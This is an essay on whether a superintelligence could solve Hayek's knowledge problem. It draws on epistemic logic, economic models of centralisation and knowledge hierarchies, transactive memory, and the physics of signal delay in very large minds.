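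Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same solution as the market. But he argued that even that mind would use something like prices, though nobody would pay them. Instead of working through every connection in the economy after each small change, it would give each scarce resource a number showing how much that resource mattered to the whole plan, and consult those numbers.

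### Distributed knowledge

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact, even if no single member does.

Suppose a chemist knows that an engineered protein contains a certain sequence, and a lawyer knows that if the protein contains that sequence, a licence covers it. The chemist has never read the licence and the lawyer has never seen the protein, so neither knows that the licence covers the protein.

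The formal definition of distributed knowledge uses possible worlds, the ways things might be. A person knows a fact if it holds in every world they can't rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if it holds in every world that no member can rule out (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015, *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*). Here there are four worlds.

| World | Chemist (knows p) | Lawyer (knows p implies q) | Both together |
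|---|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | possible | possible | possible |
| p true, q false | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| p false, q true | ruled out | possible | ruled out |
| p false, q false | ruled out | possible | ruled out |

Each of them still considers it possible that they are in a world where q is false. Together they can rule out every world but the first, so q is distributed knowledge between them.

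The definition of distributed knowledge assumes perfect reasoning. If a group's members know some axioms, they have distributed knowledge of every theorem that follows, including those nobody has proved. Distributed knowledge is therefore the most that anyone could learn by pooling what a group knows. A superintelligence might come much closer to this maximum than people do, since human knowledge probably implies a great deal that nobody has noticed.

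Common knowledge is much harder for a group to have. Everyone must know the fact, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about truthful, clever children. Two of them have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which they all knew already, and then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. Both muddy children say no the first time. Each then reasons that the other would have said yes after seeing only clean foreheads, so their own forehead must be muddy, and both say yes the second time. They could never have worked this out without the announcement, or if the father had told each child privately.

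The difference matters for a mind made of many copies. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors share one memory and know only what is in it, then anything one of them knows is common knowledge. If they have separate memories and messages might not arrive, they can't gain common knowledge by communicating, however well they reason.

The wisdom of crowds is different again, because it comes from averaging guesses. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, and their errors are independent and typically about 100 kilograms, the average will usually be off by only about three kilograms. But averaging doesn't combine premises that different people hold. If the chemist and the lawyer each give q an even chance, the average is still an even chance, although their combined knowledge proves q.

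Hayek's dispersed knowledge is messier than any of these. He called it "frequently contradictory", whereas in the standard logic everything known is true. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, study people who rely on fallible evidence. They count a person as knowing something if true evidence supports it and none of the person's other evidence contradicts that support. Suppose the chemist has a sound test result showing p, while a colleague has a result from a contaminated sample showing the opposite. The chemist knows p, but when the two pool their evidence, the results conflict and the pair doesn't know p. A group can even know less than any of its members. A superintelligence that gathered everybody's evidence would also gather their mistakes, and it might need more local facts, such as which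 laboratory is careless, to sort them out.

### Which obstacles would yield to intelligence

Volume is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as few as 60 bits per second. At that rate, eight billion people awake for 16 hours would get through about 3.5 petabytes in a day, which would fit on fewer than 200 large hard drives. The estimate leaves out what people process unconsciously, which is far more, and storing data is easier than working out what follows from it. But Nieto and Navarro (2019) argue that computers can now handle the calculations for an economy with millions of products. Volume also affects Hayek's point about statistics, because a planner in 1945 needed totals only when there were too many records to read, and a mind that could read them all could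 use the individual records instead.

Speed of change is a harder case, because signals can't travel faster than light. A message to the other side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. That would feel like a day and a half to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, so distance matters more as thought gets faster. The delay is trivial for half-empty steamers and surplus stock, which change over hours or days. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give cases where it matters, including financial trading, some combat drones and rovers on Mars, which have to operate autonomously.

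Some knowledge is hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She reacts to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but couldn't list every cue.

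A mind that watched thousands of such meetings, and learned which loans failed, might not need her to. Self-driving cars now work well, although Polanyi thought no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a narrow physical task, while the manager interprets what people mean. It adds that somebody always chooses what to record, so the data already reflect human judgements about what matters. This second argument seems to prove less than Cosmos Institute claims, because it applies to a system that has to work with a bank's old files. If people let a mind install its own cameras and microphones, it could record nearly everything and decide later what was relevant.

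Logicians face a version of this problem. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares groups that pool statements with groups that pool information directly, for instance by merging their databases or neural networks. Direct pooling can yield more, because members may be able to rule out possibilities that their language can't describe. The usual definition of distributed knowledge allows for this. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016), for example, assumes that if one member can tell two worlds apart, some mechanism can give the others the same ability. Copies of a digital mind might have such a mechanism, but a banker and a computer currently don't.

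Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts, as Reed said of what customers will buy. Cosmos Institute describes how Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 although his colleagues objected and surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People wanted one partly because it existed. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, which is the stock of what people already know, from knowledge, which arises only when people act in a particular situation. He thinks AI can collect information but can't replace the market process that creates knowledge.

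The Walkman story supports Reed's point, but it doesn't show that the seller had to be human, or that there had to be many sellers. A single mind could also launch products and wait for the results. But it would try only the ideas it thought worth trying, while an economy with many owners gives eccentric ideas more chances. A single mind that knew this could set aside a budget for ideas it thought unlikely to succeed.

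Cosmos Institute also retells a story from the economist Israel Kirzner, in which a mother buys a five-dollar toy for her crying baby and then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container. She had both at home but had never thought of combining them. Kirzner uses the story to distinguish having facts from being alert to what one could do with them. But greater intelligence seems likely to improve this kind of alertness, since the mother already had the facts she needed and failed to draw the conclusion from them.

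People also have reasons to hide or lie about what they know, but the logic puzzles assume that everyone is truthful. Suppose a machine is worth $60 to a buyer and $40 to its owner, and an arbitrator sets the price halfway between the figures they report. If both are honest, they trade at $50. If the owner reports $55 instead, the price rises to $57.50. But if the machine is worth only $50 to the buyer, reporting $55 loses the owner a sale that would have benefited both.

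Greater intelligence would make it easier to find other evidence, such as what the owner has paid for repairs. People might then hide the repair bills. The outcome would depend on how much better the superintelligence was at investigating than they were at hiding things, so it would have a large advantage over humans but perhaps none over equally capable minds.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

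Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by making local knowledge transferable and letting one decision-maker process more of it. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. The parties first decide who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the proceeds.

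They divide them by the Shapley value, a rule that imagines the parties joining the business in every possible order and gives each one the average of what it adds on arrival. The managers can cooperate only through headquarters. In one-third of the orders a manager arrives last and adds to a complete business. In one-sixth she arrives second, after headquarters, and in the remaining half she arrives before headquarters, so she adds only what she could produce alone. Her reward for a little more effort is therefore

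- G/3 + v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her café, and
- G/3 + λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés.

G is what the extra effort adds to the whole business, and v is what it adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of v she could get on her own. The number λ, at least 1, measures how much more her effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together.

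Her reward is larger under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. With α at 0.2, this means coordination has to multiply the value of her effort by more than 1.6. Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall.

This result assumes that headquarters can run a café without its manager. But in Hayek's case, only the manager has the local knowledge, and the café is useless to anyone without it. Owning the second café then doesn't help headquarters when it works with the first manager, so λ disappears from her reward under central ownership. She gets G/3 + v/6, less than she would get as an owner. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so the managers should own the cafés.

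In this model, AI changes the answer by turning the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own along with the café. The condition λ > 1 + 3α then applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention systems that learn from transcripts and eye-tracking of experts at work, and Walmart's analysis of sales at its tills.

They also consider a headquarters that can process information about only K of its N cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

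λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Cafés that headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

These are sufficient conditions, so central ownership might still be better when they aren't met. The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of all three in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this happened before modern AI, and chains can grow for many other reasons, so the figures fit the model but don't test it closely.

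The model also leaves out how headquarters gets the knowledge. A manager has good reason not to cooperate if she expects to lose her café once the company has recorded what she knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do warn that centralisation may discourage people from acquiring skills, which would leave less local knowledge to record.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb says he thinks AI could just as well have the opposite effect. He points out that a franchise's headquarters also has plenty of tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local manager does is already in the company manual. If AI gave a café owner the skills of headquarters, the owner might not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards, but expect the centre to keep its advantage wherever the parts of a business depend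 heavily on each other. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry. For a superintelligence, Goldfarb's point matters mainly if other minds have AI of similar quality.

### Is the problem one of computation?

Daron Acemoglu, another economist, had considered AI planning two years earlier in a column for Project Syndicate. He doubts that AI could do all the data collection and calculation that markets do, but his main objections would remain even if it could. Hayek was concerned with adapting to change, which requires new information as well as old. And a planner with all the facts might still use them badly. Acemoglu's example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin, he says, had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible.

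The famine is a strong argument against giving one authority so much power, but it isn't evidence that one mind couldn't have the knowledge. If anything, the argument depends on the assumption that one could. Acemoglu also worries that markets may stop keeping information decentralised, because a few large companies control the leading AI models, so he favours regulation to preserve the decentralisation that Hayek wanted.

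Others hold that no amount of computing could solve the problem. In a July 2026 statement quoted by DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines said that planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held, and that gathering knowledge for a central AI is difficult for the same reason. Davidson argues that even a company can plan internally only because it gets prices from outside markets. This is a fair criticism of extending the café model to a whole economy, since a chain of cafés buys its coffee and rents its premises at market prices.

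Cosmos Institute goes furthest, arguing that there is no fixed economy to measure because people change what they want and expect as they trade, and would change it again in response to a plan. *Is economic calculation impossible in socialism?* defends planning, arguing that recent versions of such objections are circular or based on problems that information technology has already solved.

The two sides are partly arguing about different problems. Planning is harder because an economy reacts to the plan, but weather forecasters also deal with a constantly changing system, and a planner could revise its plan every hour. Faster computing, however, doesn't produce a fact that nobody has recorded. In *Context Engineering*, cpwalker replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that an AI can process anything, and that the hard part is deciding what it needs to know. This difficulty would shrink if the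 AI could decide that for itself, but it probably wouldn't disappear, because it's often unclear whether a fact is relevant until somebody has looked at it.

### A world of many powerful minds

Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would face an economy full of other AIs. Millions of AI agents would buy and sell, each having to take the others' decisions into account, and none would be far enough ahead to predict all the rest. The economy would therefore become more complex as AIs became more powerful, and planning it would get no easier. The paper's author had made the same argument on Quora seven years earlier. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a related possibility, a "red queen" scenario in which machines multiply the contingencies that other machines must consider, but they still expect centralisation to increase if communication keeps improving.

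A reader commenting on Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) asked why an AI that was good at predicting humans wouldn't be good at predicting other AIs. It might well be, when the other AIs have no reason to hide their plans. But rival AIs, unlike humans, might get harder to predict as AI improves. A rival that gains from surprise can also choose at random, and no predictor can guess a fair coin toss more than half the time.

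Whether one mind could keep up with what the others learn depends on how much faster it is to absorb a result than to discover it. Suppose absorbing a result takes a fiftieth as long as discovering it. A mind that did nothing else could then keep up with 50 equals. Among a million equals, it would absorb 0.005% of what they discovered. If every mind became a thousand times faster, both figures would stay the same, because discoveries would also arrive a thousand times faster. This supports Marginal Revolution's claim that more powerful AI doesn't by itself make keeping up easier. Keeping up would become harder only if the number of minds grew or their results became harder to absorb.

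The argument depends heavily on no AI being far ahead of the others. A mind a thousand times faster than its rivals could keep up with 50,000 of them. Hayek's essay gives no reason to expect the rivals to stay close, and neither does the definition of superintelligence, which compares the mind only with humans.

Even among a million equally capable minds, one mind might not need to absorb everything the others discover. In Hayek's example, people who use tin can respond to a shortage by watching the price, without learning what happened to the mine. If only one discovery in 20,000 affects a mind's decisions, it needs to read only 0.005% of discoveries, provided it can tell which ones.

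## Asking other minds instead of knowing

A mind that needs something it doesn't know can learn the subject or ask a mind that already knows it. In call centres, for example, new staff learn to answer the common questions and pass the unusual ones to a more experienced colleague. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models when such an arrangement makes sense and how much each person in it should know.

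### Garicano's hierarchy

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, give a version of the model in which people differ in ability:

- Each worker meets one problem per hour and produces something only if somebody solves it.
- Some problems are more common than others. Learning takes effort, so workers learn the common ones first and stop when the next is too rare to be worth learning.
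- A worker who is stuck asks a solver, who spends all their time helping. Every request takes up the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer.
- Solvers learn rarer problems too. If a solver is also stuck, the problem goes up to a smaller layer of people who know more, and so on to the top.

Suppose that workers can solve a share q of their problems, and that each request takes h hours of a solver's time. One solver can then support

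n = 1/(h × (1 − q)) workers.

If workers solve 80% of their problems and each request for help takes six minutes, one solver can support 50 workers. If the workers learn enough to solve 90%, one solver can support 100.

This arrangement is worthwhile only because it takes effort to match a problem with somebody who can solve it. If every problem came labeled with the right colleague's name, it could go straight to that person without anyone else trying first.

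In this model, when communication gets easier, workers learn less and ask more. Each solver supports more people, and the hierarchy gains layers. When learning gets easier, people in every layer learn more and solve more problems themselves. Solvers can again support more people, because each worker asks less often. If communication is difficult enough, the hierarchy also loses layers. Information technology can therefore have either effect, since email and mobile phones make it easier to ask others, while databases and search make it easier to find things out alone.

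The hierarchy can be organized through a market instead of a firm. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg get the same result from a consulting market, where workers pay for answers, and from a referral market, where they sell the problems they can't solve. In the referral market, a problem sells for less if a very knowledgeable person has already failed to solve it, because that failure suggests it's hard.

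### Adding AI to the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents that all have the same knowledge and are plentiful compared with human time. Suppose that a worker or an AI can attempt one problem an hour, workers can solve half of their problems, an AI can solve 90%, and answering a request for help takes six minutes. One AI that only answers requests can then support 20 workers, and together they solve 18 problems an hour. If the 20 workers and the AI all worked alone, they would solve 10.9.

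An AI's best role depends on how much it knows. If it knows about as much as today's workers, it takes over routine work, and the most knowledgeable people turn to the problems it can't solve. This hurts the least knowledgeable people, who now compete with the AI and have to ask weaker problem solvers for help. If the AI knows as much as today's problem solvers, it answers questions instead, and some of those people go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable people gain the most if AI can only give advice, but total output is lower than if AI can also work independently.

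In Ide and Talamàs's model, a firm never uses AI in both layers, because all the AI agents know the same things and a copy can't answer a question that the original couldn't. The same would be true of a superintelligence and its copies, unless they had learned different things. Knowledge in the model is also cumulative, so people who know more know everything that those below them know. A superintelligence would be at the top of such a hierarchy and would have nobody to ask.

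### Learning or asking: an example

A mind may be an expert in some domains and ignorant of others, so it can both answer questions and ask them. The following example illustrates its choice with invented numbers.

Suppose a mind faces 100,000 questions over 1,000 domains, and the number of questions from the i-th most common domain is proportional to 1/i. The most common domain accounts for about 13,359 questions and the rarest for about 13. Learning a domain takes 100 units of effort, after which the mind can answer every question in that domain with no further effort. Asking another mind takes one unit per question.

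The mind should learn a domain if it will get more than 100 questions about it. It will get 13,359/i questions about the i-th domain, so it should learn the first 133 domains, which cover 73% of the questions. This takes about 40,200 units of effort in total, whereas learning everything or asking everything would take 100,000.

| Cost of learning a domain | Cost of asking a question | Domains learned | Questions they cover | Total cost |
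|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 133 | 73% | 40,200 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 13 | 42% | 7,050 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 133 | 73% | 4,020 |

If the effort of asking falls tenfold, the mind learns only 13 domains. If the effort of learning falls tenfold, it learns all 1,000. If both fall tenfold, it still learns 133, because only their ratio matters. A superintelligence would presumably be better than a human at both learning and communicating, so we can't tell from its intelligence alone whether it would be broader.

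A mind that faces more questions has reason to learn more domains. Suppose that eight copies of the mind each face 100,000 questions, and that once one copy has learned a domain, the others can have that knowledge without any effort. Even the rarest domain then comes up in 107 questions, so all 1,000 domains are worth learning. In Garicano's model each person has to learn for themselves, but if copies can share what they learn, there is much less reason to ask other minds. When knowledge goes out of date, fewer domains are worth learning. If a single mind had to relearn each domain ten times during the period, each would take 1,000 units of effort to learn, and the mind would again learn only 13.

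The result also depends on some domains being much more common than others. If all 1,000 were equally common, there would be 100 questions about each, and learning a domain would take exactly as many resources as asking those questions. A slight change in either amount would then lead the mind to learn every domain or none.

### Noticing the gap

The example assumes that the mind can tell which domain each question belongs to. But in the dispute over a protein licence, a lawyer might never realise that the outcome depends on chemistry. Ide and Talamàs assume that a mind finds out whether it can solve a problem by trying it, and that a failed attempt is obvious. The lawyer's failure isn't obvious, because a legal opinion that leaves out the chemistry can still seem complete and confident.

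Suppose the mind fails to notice one in ten of the questions it should ask, and each mistake costs ten units. The average cost of a question it should ask then rises from one unit to 1.9. The mind should learn 253 domains instead of 133, and its total cost rises from 40,200 to about 60,100.

A mind that relies on asking others could also learn a little about every domain. If five units of study are enough to recognise when a domain is relevant, the best plan is to master 140 domains and study the other 860 briefly. The total effort is then about 44,500 units. So the mind may still need very broad knowledge, although most of it can be shallow. This weakens the access claim (that what a mind has learned for itself hardly matters), but only slightly if shallow knowledge takes as little study as it does here.

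### Knowing who knows

A mind that notices a gap in its knowledge has to find someone who can fill it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called the system by which people use each other's memories "transactive memory". Each person needs only a general idea of what the other knows in detail. As Wegner put it in Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*, "You just have to remember who knows it." Wegner, Erber and Raymond compare the system to computers that keep separate memories but share a directory of what each one holds.

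In *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, Wegner (1995) says a group has to keep its directory of who knows what up to date, decide who should remember each new item, and plan how to find items later.

Wegner and colleagues tested this on dating couples. Couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when they could divide up the material in their own way. But when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers. The assigned topics probably interfered with each couple's existing division of labour.

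Search engines can play the same role as a partner. According to Harvard Magazine, a study by Wegner and others found that people remember fewer facts when they know they can search for them later. This matches the learn-or-ask example's prediction for when asking gets easier.

A directory with a thousand characters on each of eight billion people would fit on a single ten-terabyte drive. Making it accurate would be harder. For an entry such as "good at protein chemistry", somebody has to specify which proteins and judge what "good" means, and some knowledge of the domain helps with both.

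*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a manager who has a perfect directory. The manager answers no questions, but knows where each one lies along a line and what each kind of worker can do. Only one question has a known answer. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, so they get less reliable with distance from it and eventually give up. Geniuses can work out any answer from scratch, but their costs rise with the square of the distance.

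When geniuses are scarce, the manager may do best to give them questions at the point where routine methods fail, rather than those furthest from existing knowledge. Suppose that at distance d from existing knowledge, a routine answer is worth 1 − d/0.4, up to a distance of 0.4, and a genius's answer is worth 1 − 2d². Using a genius adds 0.23 at a distance of 0.1. It adds the most, 0.68, at 0.4, where routine answers become worthless. At 0.5 it adds only 0.5, because the genius's answers also lose value with distance.

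If AI geniuses then become plentiful but remain less efficient than human ones, human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage is largest. In the long run, AI also takes over all routine work unless it is much less efficient than human geniuses. A superintelligence would be more efficient than human geniuses, and if that held at every distance, the manager would have no reason to use them.

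This model assumes the manager knows who can solve each problem without having to learn it, but routing can be difficult in practice. In Li's tests, language models chose the right skill from a list of 200 only about a fifth of the time. Ide and Talamàs assume the opposite, that nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem. Real cases are probably somewhere in between, and a superintelligence that knew a little about every domain might route problems almost as well as the perfect manager.

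### Putting the question

An expert can usually answer only if the asker supplies the relevant facts, and someone who doesn't know the domain may not know which facts are relevant. In the licence dispute, the lawyer can ask a good question about chemistry because the licence names a specific sequence. The lawyer needs to know the law and where chemistry bears on it, but very little else about chemistry. A patient with a vague pain has no such document and may leave out the most important symptom.

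The expert can make up for this by asking questions in return, as doctors do, or by reading the whole file. Both take the expert's time, which is the scarce resource in Garicano's model. Digital minds might avoid the problem by sharing their complete working state. Other minds would still find it hard to pass on knowledge that nobody can put into words.

### Judging the answer

People who ask an expert often can't check what they hear. The philosopher John Hardwig opens *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He argues that it's rational to rely on people who know more, because if he tried to work everything out himself, his beliefs would be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Scientists also depend on each other because they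 lack the time or skill to check everything.

Hardwig goes further and says that a person who relies on an expert has no evidence for the belief, only a good reason to think that the expert has some. Almassi (2007) replies in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that this reason is itself evidence. Almassi seems to be right, since learning that a competent doctor has diagnosed an illness surely should make us more confident that the patient has it. But the asker still has to know that the doctor is competent. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether somebody without medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from an impostor.

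Sometimes the answer is easy to check. A person who can't find the factors of 3,599 can still multiply 59 by 61, and a computer can check a formal proof for someone who doesn't understand it. In these cases the asker needs little or no knowledge of the domain.

Otherwise the asker can judge the expert by its record, but this takes many questions. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 80%. The asker needs about 100 checked answers from each before the expected difference in their accuracy is twice its standard error. In the learn-or-ask example, the mind asks only in domains that bring fewer than 100 questions, so its own experience would never be enough to tell these two advisers apart. It would need to pool its ratings with other askers' or learn enough of the domain to judge the reasoning.

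Asking a second expert also helps if the two make independent mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and they agree, the answer is right nearly 99% of the time. Two copies of the same expert would always agree and still be wrong 10% of the time.

A superintelligence consulting another mind would have advantages that a human layperson lacks. It could spot contradictions, ask searching questions and test an explanation against neighbouring fields it already knows. As with hidden information, these advantages would help much less against an equally capable mind that had a reason to mislead it.

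### Combining answers from several fields

Some problems need answers from more than one field. The January version of *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) distinguishes two ways for minds to work together on them. In what the paper calls additive communication, a mind can only pass on a complete solution, while in superadditive communication, minds can also combine partial solutions.

Suppose a problem has a chemical side and a legal side, and the two are independent. One mind can handle the chemistry in 90% of cases and the law in 30%. Another can handle the chemistry in 40% and the law in 80%.

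| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| First mind alone | 27% |
| Second mind alone | 32% |
| Both, passing on complete solutions only | 47% |
| Both, combining partial solutions | 72% |

More than half of the gain from working together comes from combining partial solutions. Somebody has to understand those solutions well enough to fit them together, for example by recognising that "sequence" means the same thing to the chemist as it does in the licence. Errors also accumulate. If a problem needs answers from ten fields and each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right about 60% of the time.

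Current AI may not be very good at this. The July 2026 version of *The Turing Valley* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI tools tend to succeed or fail outright and have been bad at making partial progress.

Whether minds can combine partial solutions also affects how useful it is for one of them to learn more of another's field. Suppose an AI attempts 100 problems, solves 50 and refers the rest to a human, who can solve 20 of them. The AI then improves in its weak field and solves 20 more, 5 of which the human could have solved. The human now gets 30 problems and solves 15, so their success rate rises from 40% to 50%.

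This is how more general AI can raise the value of human work in Ide and Talamàs's July version, even though fewer problems need a human. But if the AI and the human could combine their knowledge perfectly, they would already have been solving those 15 problems together. The AI's improvement would then remove only problems the human was helping to solve, and human work would lose value. So learning part of an adviser's field reduces wasted questions most when the two minds are bad at combining what they know.

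### How fast an answer can arrive

Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cover the Earth's diameter. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that is nearly 12 subjective hours.

The researcher Anders Sandberg has worked out how such delays would affect very large minds. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, uses the ratio

S = length/(signal speed × cycle time).

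S is roughly the number of processing steps a system can carry out while a signal crosses it. The human brain has an S of about 1, because it is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and its neurons take about a millisecond per cycle. Sandberg also designs a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres whose parts switch in about a picosecond. Its S is about 40 billion.

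A human mind acts as a whole within a few tenths of a second. Sandberg calculates that a similar mind running at human speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 30 metres. Anything further away would be less like part of the brain and more like someone the mind exchanges messages with, though it might still belong to the same mind.

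Sandberg's solution resembles Garicano's hierarchy. In the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level systems step in when necessary. A very large mind could have more such levels. Each small region would solve common problems itself and send only unusual ones further away.

Long-distance connections also take up space. In Sandberg's Zeus design, only 1% of the links are long-range, but they fill almost the whole interior, and the processors form a layer about 1,350 metres thick at the surface. Another of his designs, a swarm of computers around a star, has an average internal delay of 660 seconds. To a mind running at a million times human speed, that would feel like 21 years.

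A mind can work on something else while it waits, so delay matters most when each question depends on the previous answer. Even then, asking may be quicker than learning. Suppose mastering a domain takes ten subjective years, and a signal takes a day and a half of subjective time to travel around the Earth's surface to the far side and back. If the expert there replied immediately, the mind could ask about 2,400 questions in those ten years.

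To a superintelligence that thought a million times faster than a human, a ten-minute wait for an expert's reply would feel like 19 years. That is almost twice as long as it would need to master the expert's domain, so learning from existing records would be faster than asking a human one question. But records wouldn't tell it whether a farmer's field had flooded that morning, so without a sensor in the field it would have to wait for the farmer's answer.

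## One mind or many specialists

We can distinguish learning a subject from asking about it only if we can tell where one mind ends and the next begins. Suppose the chemist and the lawyer in the protein dispute work for the same company. The company can deal with both the protein and the licence, so it is a generalist, although neither employee is. If we count the chemist and the lawyer as separate minds, they depend on each other, but the company counted as one mind doesn't need to ask anyone.

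Brains raise the same problem, since they have specialised regions for sight, hearing and movement. An adult whose colour vision area is damaged may never see colour again. But these regions seem to start out as generalists. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes an experiment on young kittens in which surgeons replaced the nerve fibres carrying sound to the auditory cortex with fibres carrying signals from the eyes. The area then developed representations of what the kittens saw. The paper concludes that most of the cortex runs variations of one learning method, and that its areas become specialists through experience.

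A mixture-of-experts model is also specialised inside. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) but uses only about 3 billion for each token. A small router picks which experts handle the token. The experts train together and pass their results into shared layers, so none of them could hold a conversation alone. An expert's speciality need not be a subject that a person would recognise. Goldfeder and colleagues accurately treat such models as evidence for specialisation, and most users would call one a single, general model, which is also accurate.

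The economist Glen Weyl applies the idea to much larger systems. In a talk reported by the Harvard Gazette, he said corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligences because they have capabilities that individual humans lack. Bostrom's definition excludes companies, but Weyl uses a different standard. He looks mainly at whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by its own logic, and less at whether it completes tasks as a human would. A corporation does this monitoring through its accounts and managers. It's harder to say what does the monitoring in a culture, so his standard seems to fit some of his examples much better than others.

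### Tests for one mind

Three tests help show how far a system is one mind: whether its parts share memory, whether they share goals, and how quickly they communicate.

Sotala and Valpola treat shared memory as the mark of a merged mind. They imagine artificial connections between two brains that would eventually let each mind consciously recall anything the other had stored. An economist connected to a physicist might notice a link between two phenomena that takes deep knowledge of both fields to see. Without the connection, one of them would have to explain their subject at length, and would first need some reason to think the explanation worthwhile. Asking is unreliable because people don't know what they should ask, and shared memory would help with that. A shared folder isn't shared memory in this sense, because the chemist has to know that the licence is worth opening.

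Shared goals matter because members of a large group often have reason to leave the work to others. Sotala and Valpola suggest that merging minds could solve this by giving each member the same desires as the group.

Fast communication may be necessary for a single mind, but it clearly isn't sufficient. One measure of it is Sandberg's ratio of signal delay to processing time, which is about 1 for a human brain. In 1999 he estimated the ratio at 0.01 or less for a microprocessor and about 3 for the Internet. By this measure the Internet was almost as well connected as a brain, but hardly anyone would have called it one mind, because its computers didn't share a memory or a set of goals.

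The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. According to Sotala and Valpola, surgically cutting these fibres produces two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences, attention and control of movement. Sandberg observes that the conscious mind still experiences itself as one. If both are right, feeling like one mind is poor evidence of being one. Sotala and Valpola estimate that joining two brains would probably take millions of connections, while an implant they cite had 96 electrodes.

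| | Shared memory | Shared goals | Fast internal communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Firm | Its files, but not what employees know | Partly, through pay and contracts | No |
| Copies of one mind | What they knew before copying, and whatever they share later | At first, with exceptions | Depends on their speed and distance |
| Planet-sized computer | Possible | Possible | At about human speed |

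A firm is slow because its members have to wait for each other. If a colleague takes an hour to answer an email and a thought takes a third of a second, the person waiting has time for more than 10,000 thoughts.

Copies do well on all three tests when they are first made, but they immediately start to learn different things. Their goals can also conflict from the start if those goals refer to the copy itself. For example, if each copy's goal is its own survival, the goals of two copies conflict when there is only enough hardware to run one.

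Whether a planet-sized computer is one mind may depend on how fast it runs. Sandberg gives a size limit of 30,000 kilometres for a mind running at human speed. His Zeus is 18,000 kilometres across, so it could act as a whole at up to about 1.7 times human speed. At higher speeds, its distant parts would fall behind one another. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* argues that a mind can't "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation.

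Sandberg is more hopeful, because people already feel that they consciously started actions that faster, lower levels of the brain began several hundred milliseconds earlier. He conjectures that a much larger mind with more levels could keep its unity in the same way, with a slow top level that feels as if it is doing everything in real time. This is possible, but the top level would then be like a chief executive, who doesn't know everything the rest of the company knows.

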